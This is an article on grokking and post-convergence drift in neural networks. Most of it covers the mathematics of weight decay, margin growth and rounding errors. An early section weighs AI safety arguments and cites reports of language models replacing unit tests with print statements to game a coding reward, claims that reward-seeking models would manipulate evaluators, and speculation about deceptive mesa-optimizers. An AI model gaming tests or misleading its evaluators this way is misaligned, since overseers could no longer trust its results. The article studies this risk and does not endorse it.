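# Post-convergence drift in neural network training: regularization versus pressure from the training objective

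## Grokking and the worry about loopholes

Post-convergence drift is the change in a neural network's weights that continues after its training objective has stopped improving. At this stage, the network fits its data or collects nearly all the available reward, and the usual training curves are flat. Its weights can still keep moving for a long time, and they occasionally settle into a solution quite unlike the first one.

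The best-known example of post-convergence drift is grokking, in which a network quickly memorises its training examples and then, after a long stretch with no visible progress, begins to answer unseen questions correctly. Some writers on AI safety worry that if long training can move a network far from its first solution, it might also move one towards exploiting loopholes in its objective. Whether this worry is justified depends on what causes the drift, and in grokking the cause is usually something other than the objective.

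### Training, fitting and reward

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales each move.

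Developers normally hold some examples back from training. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples the network trains on, and test accuracy (or validation accuracy) is the share on the held-back examples. A network with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy has overfitted, meaning it has fitted the training examples without learning a pattern that carries over to new ones. A common remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. This limits the norm, a measure of the weights' overall size equal to the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a kind of regularization, an influence on the weights that does not come from the primary objective, which is the loss or reward developers want to improve.

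Reinforcement learning trains a network with scores instead of desired outputs. The network serves as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action is a piece of text. The policy produces samples, a person or program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more probable. The update depends only on the reward, not on how the policy obtained it.

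### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. In the run that made the phenomenon famous, the task was division modulo 97. Numbers in modular arithmetic wrap around like the hours on a clock. Here, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The numbers were represented by arbitrary symbols, which gave the network no information about this structure. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

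Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise the table.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing a further 1 percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together.

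On the same permutation task, they compared ways of regularizing the network. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Decay toward the network's initial weights instead of zero also helped, though less, and so did adding noise to the updates. From this they inferred that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit of weight decay.

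Power and colleagues ran their million-step experiment without weight decay to show how long generalisation can be delayed. Most of their other runs did use it, and later summaries tend to confuse the two. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), for instance, describe the original network in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* as trained with weight decay, though they add that the role of weight decay in grokking remains debated. Thilak et al. (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, report that without explicit regularization, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of "slingshots", bursts of instability that adaptive optimizers produce late in training. Weight decay is therefore the usual and best understood driver of grokking, but not the only one.

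### Two forces on the weights

With weight decay switched on, each training step has the form

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ),

where the coefficient λ sets the strength of the decay. This is ordinary gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², half of λ times the squared norm. The term ∇L pulls the weights toward a better fit. The term λθ pulls them toward zero whatever the data happen to be. Early in training the network fits badly, ∇L is large, and the decay hardly shows. Once the network fits its data and ∇L is close to zero, the step reduces to

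θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ.

Power and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, so each step multiplied the weights by 0.999. (Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the loss term but leaves the shrinkage in this form.) Shrinkage alone would halve every weight in about 700 steps, but when it starts to worsen the fit, ∇L grows again and counteracts it. The weights therefore move among settings that all fit the data, toward those with a smaller norm. Boursier and colleagues prove a result of this kind for weak decay, and they point out that it does not by itself imply any improvement in test performance.

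However, even when the training loss is close to zero, the primary objective can keep changing the network long after accuracy has levelled off. Accuracy measures only whether the network's favoured answer is right, whereas the loss also depends on how much probability that answer gets. A network that puts probability 0.95 on every correct answer has perfect training accuracy and a loss of about 0.05 per example; at probability 0.99 the accuracy is the same and the loss is about 0.01. Rohin Shah discussed this in a comment on Quintin Pope's *Hypothesis* (2022), a forum essay about why gradient descent might favour general solutions. He argued that if memorisation already gave every right answer a probability near 1, the gradients would vanish and the network would stay the same, at least without something like weight decay, but grokking networks do change.

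Pope questioned the idea that a falling training loss drives the change. In one replication, the validation loss began to drop around step 13,000, but the floor of the training loss did not start to fall until about step 23,000, so whatever began the improvement was not lowering the training loss at first. One replication cannot settle the matter, but the exchange shows why writers should specify which measure has saturated, or stopped improving, because training accuracy can saturate long before training loss does.

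### From grokking to loopholes

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in, such as a set of tests, a human rating or a game score. An exploit, or loophole solution, scores well on this primary objective without doing what the designers intended. Most of the literature calls the pursuit of exploits reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes it as obtaining high reward through flaws in the reward signal without accomplishing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a badly chosen reward from exploits of bugs and omissions in the training environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

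The worry is that a policy that has settled on the intended solution may later leave it for a loophole. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a shift of this kind in two small language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. A model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test, but it could also rewrite the tests. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests with checks that their own code then failed. Since this earned little, they shifted toward genuine attempts to solve the problems. Later they began replacing the tests with print statements that cannot fail, and this hack dominated the rest of training.

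Grokking seems to offer a general reason to expect such moves, even from a model that is already doing well. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training can leave its first successful solution far behind.
2. Something keeps pushing on the weights after that success.
3. An exploit scores at least as well as the intended solution.
4. So long training tends to reach exploits.

The first premise draws on the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that the end point of training can be "overdetermined", with the early stages making little difference to it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post on the same theme, lists "grokking-like phase transitions which wipe out early circuits" among the possible reasons for this, and describes a hypothetical training run in which a safety property looks stable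 until a late change destroys it. The post is mostly agnostic about whether real training works that way. The second premise is the two-force update.

Ajeya Cotra gives the third premise its strongest support in the *Appendices* to her essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover. Human evaluators have blind spots, so the behaviour that earns the most reward will sometimes include manipulating them. Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue reward this way is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short of the optimum. She would want researchers to predict such shortfalls successfully many times before she relied on one.

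Each premise is defensible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Premise 2 is about weight decay and similar regularizers, which push the weights toward a small norm, and nothing in the list connects that push to the score in premise 3.

Headroom is the gap between the reward a model now gets and the most it could get by any behaviour within its reach. (Joe Carlsmith's term "slack" refers instead to how far training allows behaviour that earns less than the maximum.) Under the coding reward above, a model whose code always compiles and that honestly solves 60 percent of the problems averages 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3 points. The print-statement hack earns 3.5, so the model has headroom of 1.2. A model that honestly solves every problem already earns 3.5 and has no headroom.

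In the first of these models, the reward itself can push the policy toward the hack, provided the policy tries it at least occasionally, and grokking plays no part in the explanation. The same is true of Cotra's argument, since the behaviour she describes earns more reward than honesty does. The late appearance of an exploit does not show that something other than the reward caused it, because the policy may simply have taken a long time to find it. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Across 325 coding runs, they found that the onset varied widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem. It also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

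In the second model, the hack and the honest solution receive exactly the same reward, so only regularization can push training from one to the other, and it favours the solution with the smaller norm. That could be the exploit, but in the arithmetic experiments it was the intended solution. The closest thing to a loophole there was the memorised table, which continued training replaced with a rule that worked on new equations. The argument therefore also has to assume that the exploit is the simpler solution in whatever sense the regularizer measures. Hubinger says in passing in his talk that once a deceptive model performs equally well whatever its goals are, no gradient updates act on those goals, "at least except for regularization updates", which are the only updates the argument from grokking concerns.

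### A forum argument and a reply

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a 2022 forum post, describes a hypothetical reinforcement learner that keeps training after it has memorised a complicated optimal policy. Further training could replace some of the memorised behaviour with a mesa-optimizer, a part of the network that itself searches for actions serving some goal. A general-purpose search procedure may be simpler than a long list of memorised responses. According to the post, the mesa-optimizer takes over a set of situations when the memorised behaviour there is more complex than the mesa-optimizer and the rule for when to use it combined. Reward stays the same throughout, and regularization, which the post describes as "tiny rewards for being a simpler AI", drives the change. Because training selects the mesa-optimizer only for matching the old behaviour, its goals in other situations could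 be anything.

This argument is more careful than the four-step version because it includes the missing premise and a reason the worrying solution would be simpler. It also concerns a slightly different danger, since a component with unwanted goals that behaves well during training is not yet exploiting the reward. But the post's closing scenario also involves pressure from the training objective. The optimizer takes over quickly because it "substantially improves performance", which cannot happen if the memorised policy was already optimal. The post places its most dangerous case before overfitting sets in, when performance can still improve. That case may well deserve attention, but it depends on this room for improvement, so grokking is poor evidence for it.

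A commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the grokking work does not provide a mechanism, because the setups that produce grokking differ materially from the training of large language models. LawrenceC saw grokking as a hint of a more general pattern, in which simple solutions that generalise often exist but need many parts of the network to line up, and various kinds of regularization favour them once there is enough data.

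The evidence on setups mostly supports the reply. *Omnigrok* (2022), one of the papers LawrenceC linked, locates overfitting solutions at large weight norms and reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules as well as arithmetic. Outside arithmetic, though, the effect was weaker and needed a somewhat non-standard setup. Boursier and colleagues list the ingredients as small datasets, large initial weights and weight decay. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* reports that even the placement of a normalization layer strongly affects how fast a transformer groks. However, the forum post relays speculation by the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum that grokking is everywhere in large models, and that smooth loss curves are the sum of many small instances of it. If they are right, grokking also happens in ordinary training, and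 the special setups only make it visible. That would strengthen premise 1 considerably, but it would not connect premises 2 and 3, because a general preference for simple solutions is not a preference for exploits.

How much grokking can tell us about loopholes therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a model with no reward left to gain could still drift into an exploit. The second is under what conditions the exploit is also the simpler solution, since a push toward simplicity would then be enough to lead a network to it.

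## How weight decay moves a network that already fits its data

Both questions depend on how a network moves when something other than reward pushes on its weights. Weight decay is the best understood of these pressures. Researchers have proved where it leads for some networks, and experimenters can roughly predict how long it takes. Nearly all of this work concerns supervised training, where the network learns from examples with known answers and the training loss plays the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning.

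### A fast phase and a slow phase

A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so the weight settings that fit perfectly usually form a connected set, called the zero-loss manifold, rather than isolated points. A manifold is a surface that looks flat up close, though it may be curved and have very many dimensions. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, the zero-loss manifold is the level floor of a long valley, and the weights can move along it from one perfect fit to another without introducing any training errors.

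Boursier and colleagues work out how weight decay moves a network along this floor. They analyse gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights change continuously with time t:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ.

In the limit as λ goes to zero, the path with weight decay becomes indistinguishable from the path without it over any fixed stretch of time. In this fast phase, the weights move down into the valley and arrive where training on the loss alone would have ended.

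The slow phase takes place over times of order 1/λ. Writing s = λt for time on this slower clock, the same equation becomes

dθ/ds = −θ − (1/λ)∇L(θ).

The decay now has a fixed strength, while the loss term carries a factor of 1/λ that grows without limit as λ shrinks. Whenever the weights leave the valley floor, the loss pulls them back almost at once. Any part of the decay that points off the floor is therefore cancelled, and only the part that points along it has a lasting effect. In the limit the motion is

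dθ/ds = −P(θ)θ,

where P(θ) is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that run along the manifold at θ. This is gradient descent on half the squared norm, ½‖θ‖², confined to the manifold. It starts where the fast phase ended. The norm can only fall, because ½‖θ‖² changes at the rate −‖P(θ)θ‖², which is never positive. The slide stops where P(θ)θ = 0, meaning that the decay points straight off the manifold and has no part left along it. Such a point need not have the smallest norm on the whole manifold, since the slide can also come to rest at a local minimum.

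The proof requires that the loss is smooth, that the path without weight decay stays bounded, and that the points where the gradient vanishes form a smooth connected manifold around the point where that path ends. Every point on the manifold must be a local minimum, and the loss must curve upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction off the manifold.

Boundedness is the most restrictive of these conditions in practice. A classifier that separates its training data can always lower its loss further by scaling up its weights, which raises the probability of answers that are already right. Without weight decay, its weights grow forever and never reach a minimum of the loss. The original grokking experiments were classification tasks, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. It also does not cover networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit whose response has a kink.

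The theorem matches experiments well within its scope. In one, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 by 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The table had rank 3, meaning it was a sum of three simple patterns. The model quickly fitted the visible entries using many patterns, but it got the hidden entries wrong. Much later, with the training loss still near zero, all but three of the patterns faded and the model predicted the hidden entries correctly. A small ReLU network behaved similarly, although the proof does not apply to it.

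But the theorem makes no assumptions about where the data come from, so it cannot guarantee a lower test loss. To explain grokking, Boursier and colleagues add the separate observation that solutions with smaller norms often generalise better.

### The same result as constrained optimization

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a very similar result by a different argument. After memorisation, training approximately minimises ‖θ‖² subject to L(θ) = 0.

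Under gradient flow, the loss plus the penalty λ‖θ‖² can never increase. If the drift begins at zero loss with squared norm N, this total starts at λN, so the loss can never exceed λN. A small enough λ therefore keeps the network as close to the manifold as one likes. Musat then shows that the loss gradient near the manifold is almost perpendicular to it, and gets closer to perpendicular as the network gets closer to the manifold. The gradient therefore keeps the network near the manifold but barely moves it along the manifold, so that movement comes from weight decay.

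Among all the directions that preserve the fit, the network should move in the one that reduces the norm fastest. Musat tested this in small two-layer networks trained on modular addition by comparing each weight update with an estimate of that direction. The two agreed best while the networks were grokking. Like Boursier and colleagues, Musat assumes a smooth network and very weak decay, and the proofs use squared error instead of the usual classification loss.

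### Three weights and one training example

One of Musat's illustrations is small enough to solve by hand. A model predicts w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 and has a single training example, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and answer 3. It fits this example exactly when

w1 + w2 + w3 = 3,

which is a flat plane in the space of the three weights. Suppose that the fast phase ends at (3, 0, 0), so that the model has learned to triple the first number and ignore the others.

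The starting point is the sum of (1, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to the plane, and (2, −1, −1), which lies along it. The loss prevents the first part from shrinking, while weight decay shrinks the second at rate λ. The path is therefore

w(t) = (1, 1, 1) + e^(−λt)(2, −1, −1).

The entries of (2, −1, −1) add to zero, so the three weights always sum to 3 and the training loss stays at zero. The squared norm is 3 + 6e^(−2λt), which falls from 9 to 3. The weights are about (1.74, 0.63, 0.63) at time 1/λ and end at (1, 1, 1). With decay of finite strength, the loss is slightly above zero. For example, if the loss is half the squared error and λ is 0.01, the sum of the weights settles at about 2.99.

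If the task was to add three numbers, the drift has moved the weights to the correct rule. For the inputs (2, 1, 0), the starting weights predict 6, and the final weights predict the correct answer, 3. When the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared test error equals the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. In this small example of grokking, that error falls from 6 to 0 as 6e^(−2λt) while the training loss does not change.

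If the true rule were instead (3, 0, 0), the task would be to triple the first number. The training example and every step of the path would be the same, but the model would start with a perfect solution. Its test error would rise from 0 to 6 as 6(1 − e^(−λt))², and no measurement on the training data could reveal this. Weight decay would replace the correct solution with an incorrect one because the incorrect one fits the data equally well and has a smaller norm.

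Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, proves a general version of this for models that are linear in their weights. Late in training, the gap between the test loss at step k and its final value is approximately

Aρ^k + Bρ^(2k),

where ρ is slightly below 1. B cannot be negative, but A can have either sign, so the drift may lower the test loss or raise it. In the three-weight example ρ^k corresponds to e^(−λt). When the true rule is (1, 1, 1), A is 0 and B is 6, and the error falls to its final value. When the true rule is (3, 0, 0), A is −12 and B is 6, and the error climbs to it. Kim attributes much confusion about grokking to the habit of treating the smallest-norm fit and the best fit to new data as the same point. They coincide only under additional assumptions about the task.

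### Why the general rule is often the cheaper one

In modular arithmetic the drift does lead to the right rule, which calls for an explanation. The best-known one comes from Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues, who published *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* in 2023. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. They proposed that a grokking network contains two competing circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the general rule. The memorising circuit is quicker to learn, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same weight norm. (Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.)

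This account fits classification better than the valley-floor picture does. The classification loss always falls as the logits for the right answers grow, while weight decay penalises the norm needed to produce them. Together, these pressures gradually shift weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. Each additional example is another arbitrary fact for the memorising circuit to store, so its norm has to grow. The general circuit already gives the right answer to the new example, so its norm can stay the same. As a rough illustration, suppose that memorising takes 1 unit of squared norm per example and that the general rule takes 500 units in total. Memorising then requires a smaller norm until the training set reaches 500 examples, after which the general rule does. This break-even point is the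 critical dataset size.

This account predicts "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising. Varma, Shah and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a subset of their training data smaller than the critical size. The general rule still answered every example in the subset correctly, but test accuracy collapsed, because memorising so few examples required a smaller weight norm than the general rule did. The critical size did not depend noticeably on the strength of the weight decay. This also fits the account, since stronger decay makes the network switch circuits faster without changing which circuit needs the smaller norm.

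Ungrokking is the second half of the three-weight example happening in a real network. It is good evidence that the drift is toward whichever solution fits the data with the lowest norm, whether or not that solution is the correct rule.

A low norm may not be enough for a network to generalise, though. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, study a one-layer transformer on tasks where only a few input positions matter. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each position contributes to the output, has to give enough attention to each relevant position. If one gets too little, the later layers cannot recover the missing information unless their weights are very large. Hidajat and colleagues report networks with matched norms that failed to generalise for this reason.

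Hidajat and colleagues also give the loss a larger role in their explanation of the delay. Once the later layers have memorised the data, the loss is close to zero, and so is the gradient that could improve the attention. Weight decay then erodes the memorised solution until the loss rises noticeably, and the renewed gradient trains the attention to select the right tokens. In the accounts by Boursier and colleagues and by Musat, the loss only keeps the network on the manifold during the slow phase. The two explanations need not conflict, because the theorems describe the limit of vanishing decay, whereas real training uses decay strong enough to disturb the fit. But if Hidajat and colleagues are right about transformers, the primary objective helps to build the new solution even in standard grokking, and weight decay enables this by weakening the memorised solution.

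### How long the drift takes

In the theory, the slow phase takes a flow time of order 1/λ. Gradient descent with learning rate η covers a flow time of about ηk in k steps, so the slow phase takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. With the usual settings of Power and colleagues, this comes to 1,000 steps. The actual delay is usually several times longer, since it also depends on how far the weights have to move.

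Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, tested the effects of weight decay, depth, architecture and activation function (the response curve of a network's units). Their networks learned addition modulo 97 from 20 percent of the possible sums. They defined the delay as the number of steps between reaching 99 percent accuracy on the training data and reaching 99 percent on the remaining sums. One set of runs trained a four-layer network without attention by gradient descent with momentum for up to 400,000 steps, with three runs at each strength of decay, λ. The last column of the table gives the delay multiplied by λ, which should be constant if the delay is proportional to 1/λ.

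| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never memorised | – |

For decay strengths between 0.0001 and 0.001, the delay follows the prediction closely. Manir and Rupa describe a narrow range of decay strengths in which grokking occurs, but the lower edge of that range may only reflect when they stopped training. At λ = 0.00001, the same scaling predicts a delay of more than two million steps, over five times their limit. The upper edge is more meaningful because at λ = 0.002 the decay was too strong for the network to fit its data, so there was no fitted solution for the decay to move.

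Their transformer followed the rule much less closely. They trained it with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Raising λ fifty-fold, from 0.1 to 5, shortened the mean delay only about eightfold, from 202,667 steps to 24,000. Between those settings, the mean delay rose from 35,333 steps at λ = 0.5 to 65,333 at λ = 2. Each setting had only three runs, and their delays varied widely, so it is hard to say how much of this is noise.

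The other factors mattered too, mostly in combination. Under one group of settings, two-layer networks grokked in four runs out of five, four-layer networks in none, and eight-layer networks in three. The eight-layer networks had extra connections and normalization to keep training stable. Four-layer networks can also grok, since wider ones with weaker decay and a higher learning rate did so in all five runs, after 45,600 steps on average. Under these second settings, replacing the activation function GELU with ReLU lengthened the mean delay to 196,800 steps. The factor 1/(ηλ) describes how the delay changes with the decay, but the delay can differ fourfold between networks with the same η and λ.

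Kim adds a correction for momentum, a common technique in which each update carries over a fraction β of the previous one. If the decay enters through the gradient, momentum accumulates it as well, and the time scale becomes (1 − β)/(ηλ), which makes the drift ten times faster at the usual β of 0.9. If the decay acts directly on the weights, as it does in AdamW, the time scale remains 1/(ηλ). To test the first formula in a nonlinear network, Kim trained a small one on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90 percent test accuracy, the number of steps this took grew as (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01, where the theory predicts 1. All the runs shared one starting point and one split of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results depend on either.

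For AdamW itself, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, propose the formula

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

V_mem is the squared norm when the network has just memorised its data, and V* is the squared norm at which it begins to generalise. The factor κ corrects for the optimizer and was about 0.24 in the paper's one-layer transformers, so the norm shrank roughly four times more slowly than under plain gradient descent. In the main setting, η was 0.001, λ was 1, and the squared norm had to fall from about 11,900 to 2,500, which gives a delay of roughly 3,100 steps.

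Truong and colleagues fitted κ and V* in that one setting and then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and decay strengths. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the average error was 17.7 percent, about as large as the differences between repeated runs of the same setting. The formula did much worse on some other tasks, with an average error of 67 percent for addition modulo 53. They have no theory that predicts κ, so it must be measured again for each type of network.

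In their most useful experiment for this question, they let nine networks memorise the data, then continued training three as before, switched off weight decay in three, and held the weight norm fixed in three. The three that continued as before all grokked, and the other six did not. In the runs without decay, the norm began to grow, as expected if the classification loss was still enlarging the weights. The loss was therefore still moving these networks, but they did not learn the general rule within the length of the experiment. Networks in other setups do grok without weight decay, so this result shows what drove grokking only in this setup.

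Lowering the norm by shrinking all the weights by the same factor mostly rescales the logits and leaves the network's highest-scoring answers unchanged. To generalise, the weights also have to change direction. In the same experiment, the weights of the networks that grokked had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorisation by the time test accuracy rose, compared with only about 12 degrees in the six networks that did not grok. Truong and colleagues also multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at the moment of memorisation. This made little difference to the delay, although with three runs they could only have detected a change of about 30 percent or more.

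### Other penalties lead to other solutions

If grokking comes from a slow push along the zero-loss manifold, then a different penalty should be able to cause it too. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) confirm this in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. They replaced the ℓ2 norm used in weight decay with either the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero, or the nuclear norm, which favours matrices made up of few patterns. A small network learning addition modulo 97 grokked under all three penalties. Smaller values of ηλ gave longer delays each time, where λ is now the strength of the penalty in use. They also prove, under certain conditions on the loss, that the penalty reaches a low value after on the order of 1/(ηλ) further steps.

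With the ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ2 norm rose during training while the network went on to generalise. A change to the three-weight example shows how this can happen. On the original plane the ℓ1 penalty has no preference between (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), since both have an ℓ1 norm of 3. But let the training example have inputs (2, 1, 1) and answer 6, so that the constraint is

2w1 + w2 + w3 = 6.

The fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm is now (2, 1, 1), with a squared norm of 6 and an ℓ1 norm of 4. The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (3, 0, 0), with a squared norm of 9 and an ℓ1 norm of 3. Weight decay moves a network from (3, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1), and an ℓ1 penalty moves it straight back, raising the squared norm from 6 to 9. If the true rule is to triple the first number, the ℓ1 penalty produces grokking, while weight decay does the reverse.

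Notsawo and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale. They trained a linear model with 100 weights on 30 noiseless measurements, where the true rule used only 5 of the 100 inputs. With a weak ℓ1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and recovered the true rule much later. With weight decay alone, the test error also changed abruptly late in training, but the model did not find the rule, and they prove that it could not. When there are fewer measurements than weights, the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm has no component that leaves the measurements unchanged, while a sparse rule generally does. They call this late change "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work on linear classifiers.

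Changes in the ℓ2 norm, whether up or down, are therefore an unreliable sign of whether a network is learning the true rule. Whether a penalty favors that rule depends on whether the rule has a low value of the measure being penalized. Training can also favor low values of a measure that doesn't appear in the code. Notsawo and colleagues found that, in linear models with several layers, gradient descent from small initial weights reached sparse solutions without an explicit penalty.

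## What keeps a network changing without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. Power and colleagues saw this in their million-step run, and researchers have since found several more cases. These cases look like counterexamples to the claim that grokking needs regularization, so it matters what was changing the weights in each.

With λ set to zero, the training step is θ ← θ − η∇L. If the weights still move, either the primary objective still has a gradient or something else is affecting the updates, such as noise from random sampling or rounding error. Any of these can happen while accuracy stays flat.

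### How far the remaining loss can carry a network

Even a small loss can move a network a long way if training lasts long enough. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is also the square of the speed at which the weights move. Adding this up over a time T and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit on the distance they travel:

distance ≤ √(T × (L_start − L_end)).

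The loss cannot fall below zero, so the loss at the start of the period limits how far the weights can travel. If training continues for ten million steps at a learning rate of 0.001 (a flow time of 10,000), a remaining loss of 0.05 allows the weights to travel a distance of up to 22, and a remaining loss of 0.0001 allows up to 1. For comparison, the whole drift in the three-weight example covered about 2.4. If the loss is exactly zero, the weights cannot move. The limit does not hold for Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale the gradient.

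### Cross-entropy never reaches zero

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the loss that depends on the probability of the right answer. With two possible answers, let the margin m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The loss on that example is

log(1 + e^(−m)).

The network answers correctly as soon as the margin m is above zero, when the loss is still close to 0.69. At a margin of 5 the loss is about 0.0067, and at a margin of 10 it is about 0.000045. The loss never reaches zero at a finite margin, so increasing the margin always lowers the primary objective.

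The benefit of raising the margin shrinks very fast as the margin grows. If training could raise the margin m directly, m would grow at a rate of about e^(−m), so it would be roughly the logarithm of the training time. Going from a margin of 10 to 20 would take about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

This slow growth can also change which answers the network gives. Suppose a classifier scores an input (x1, x2) as w1x1 + w2x2 and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Its two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have the correct answer "yes". The margins on these examples are w1 and w2, and under gradient flow each weight w grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). Starting from (5, 1), the weights reach about (5.51, 4.60) at time 100 and (7.04, 6.90) at time 1,000. The smaller weight catches up because its example still has the larger loss.

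Training accuracy stays at 100 percent throughout, but the score on the unseen input (−1, 2) starts at −3 and turns positive at about time 12, so the classifier's answer changes from "no" to "yes". If "yes" is correct, this is a small example of grokking without any penalty, noise or rounding, but if the correct answer is "no", continued training has introduced an error.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved the general result for linear classifiers in 2018. When some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent on this kind of loss makes the weights grow in proportion to log t. Their direction converges to the max-margin solution, which has the largest possible margin on the worst-fitted training example for a given norm. In the example above, that direction is (1, 1).

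Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended this to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that constant. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow keeps increasing a smoothed version of the margin divided by the weight norm raised to that same power. Any direction the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but in a nonlinear network it may not give the largest possible margin.

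Maximizing the margin for a given norm is equivalent to minimizing the norm for a given margin. Cross-entropy alone therefore pushes the network toward solutions similar to those favored by weight decay, even though the norm grows throughout.

The primary objective never stops changing the weights, but with plain gradient descent the change can be far too slow to matter. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Lyu and other collaborators that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about 10^100 steps of gradient descent.

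### Rounding errors that stop learning

Rounding is a further obstacle. Computers calculate the probability of the right answer as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and single-precision numbers carry only about seven significant digits. Once the margin m is large enough, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient on the right answer's logit are both exactly zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the cutoff at a margin of about 16.6 in single precision and 36.7 in double precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, it is only about 5.5.

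Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this effect softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. They argued that it is why grokking so often fails without regularization. In their main experiments, they trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113 with no weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse set in. Double precision postponed the collapse and let test accuracy climb further. When they artificially set the gradient on the right answers to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

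When trained on only 40 percent of the possible sums, the network made no progress on the test set in either precision. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential inside the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which keeps the softmax sums within range. The network then grokked without regularization, and its norm rose substantially in the process. Because the replacement also changes the loss, this result doesn't quite show that ordinary cross-entropy would have led to the same outcome. Barron and colleagues provide better evidence by computing ordinary cross-entropy accurately. With no weight decay, their network's test accuracy on a² + b² modulo 97 rose smoothly to 85 percent.

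Prieto and colleagues also explain why the margins grow so large. They found that soon after a network fits its data, most of the gradient points toward scaling up the weights, which doesn't change its predictions. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment.

To test whether this scaling causes the delay, they built an optimizer that removes it. At each step it uses only the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the current weights:

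∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ.

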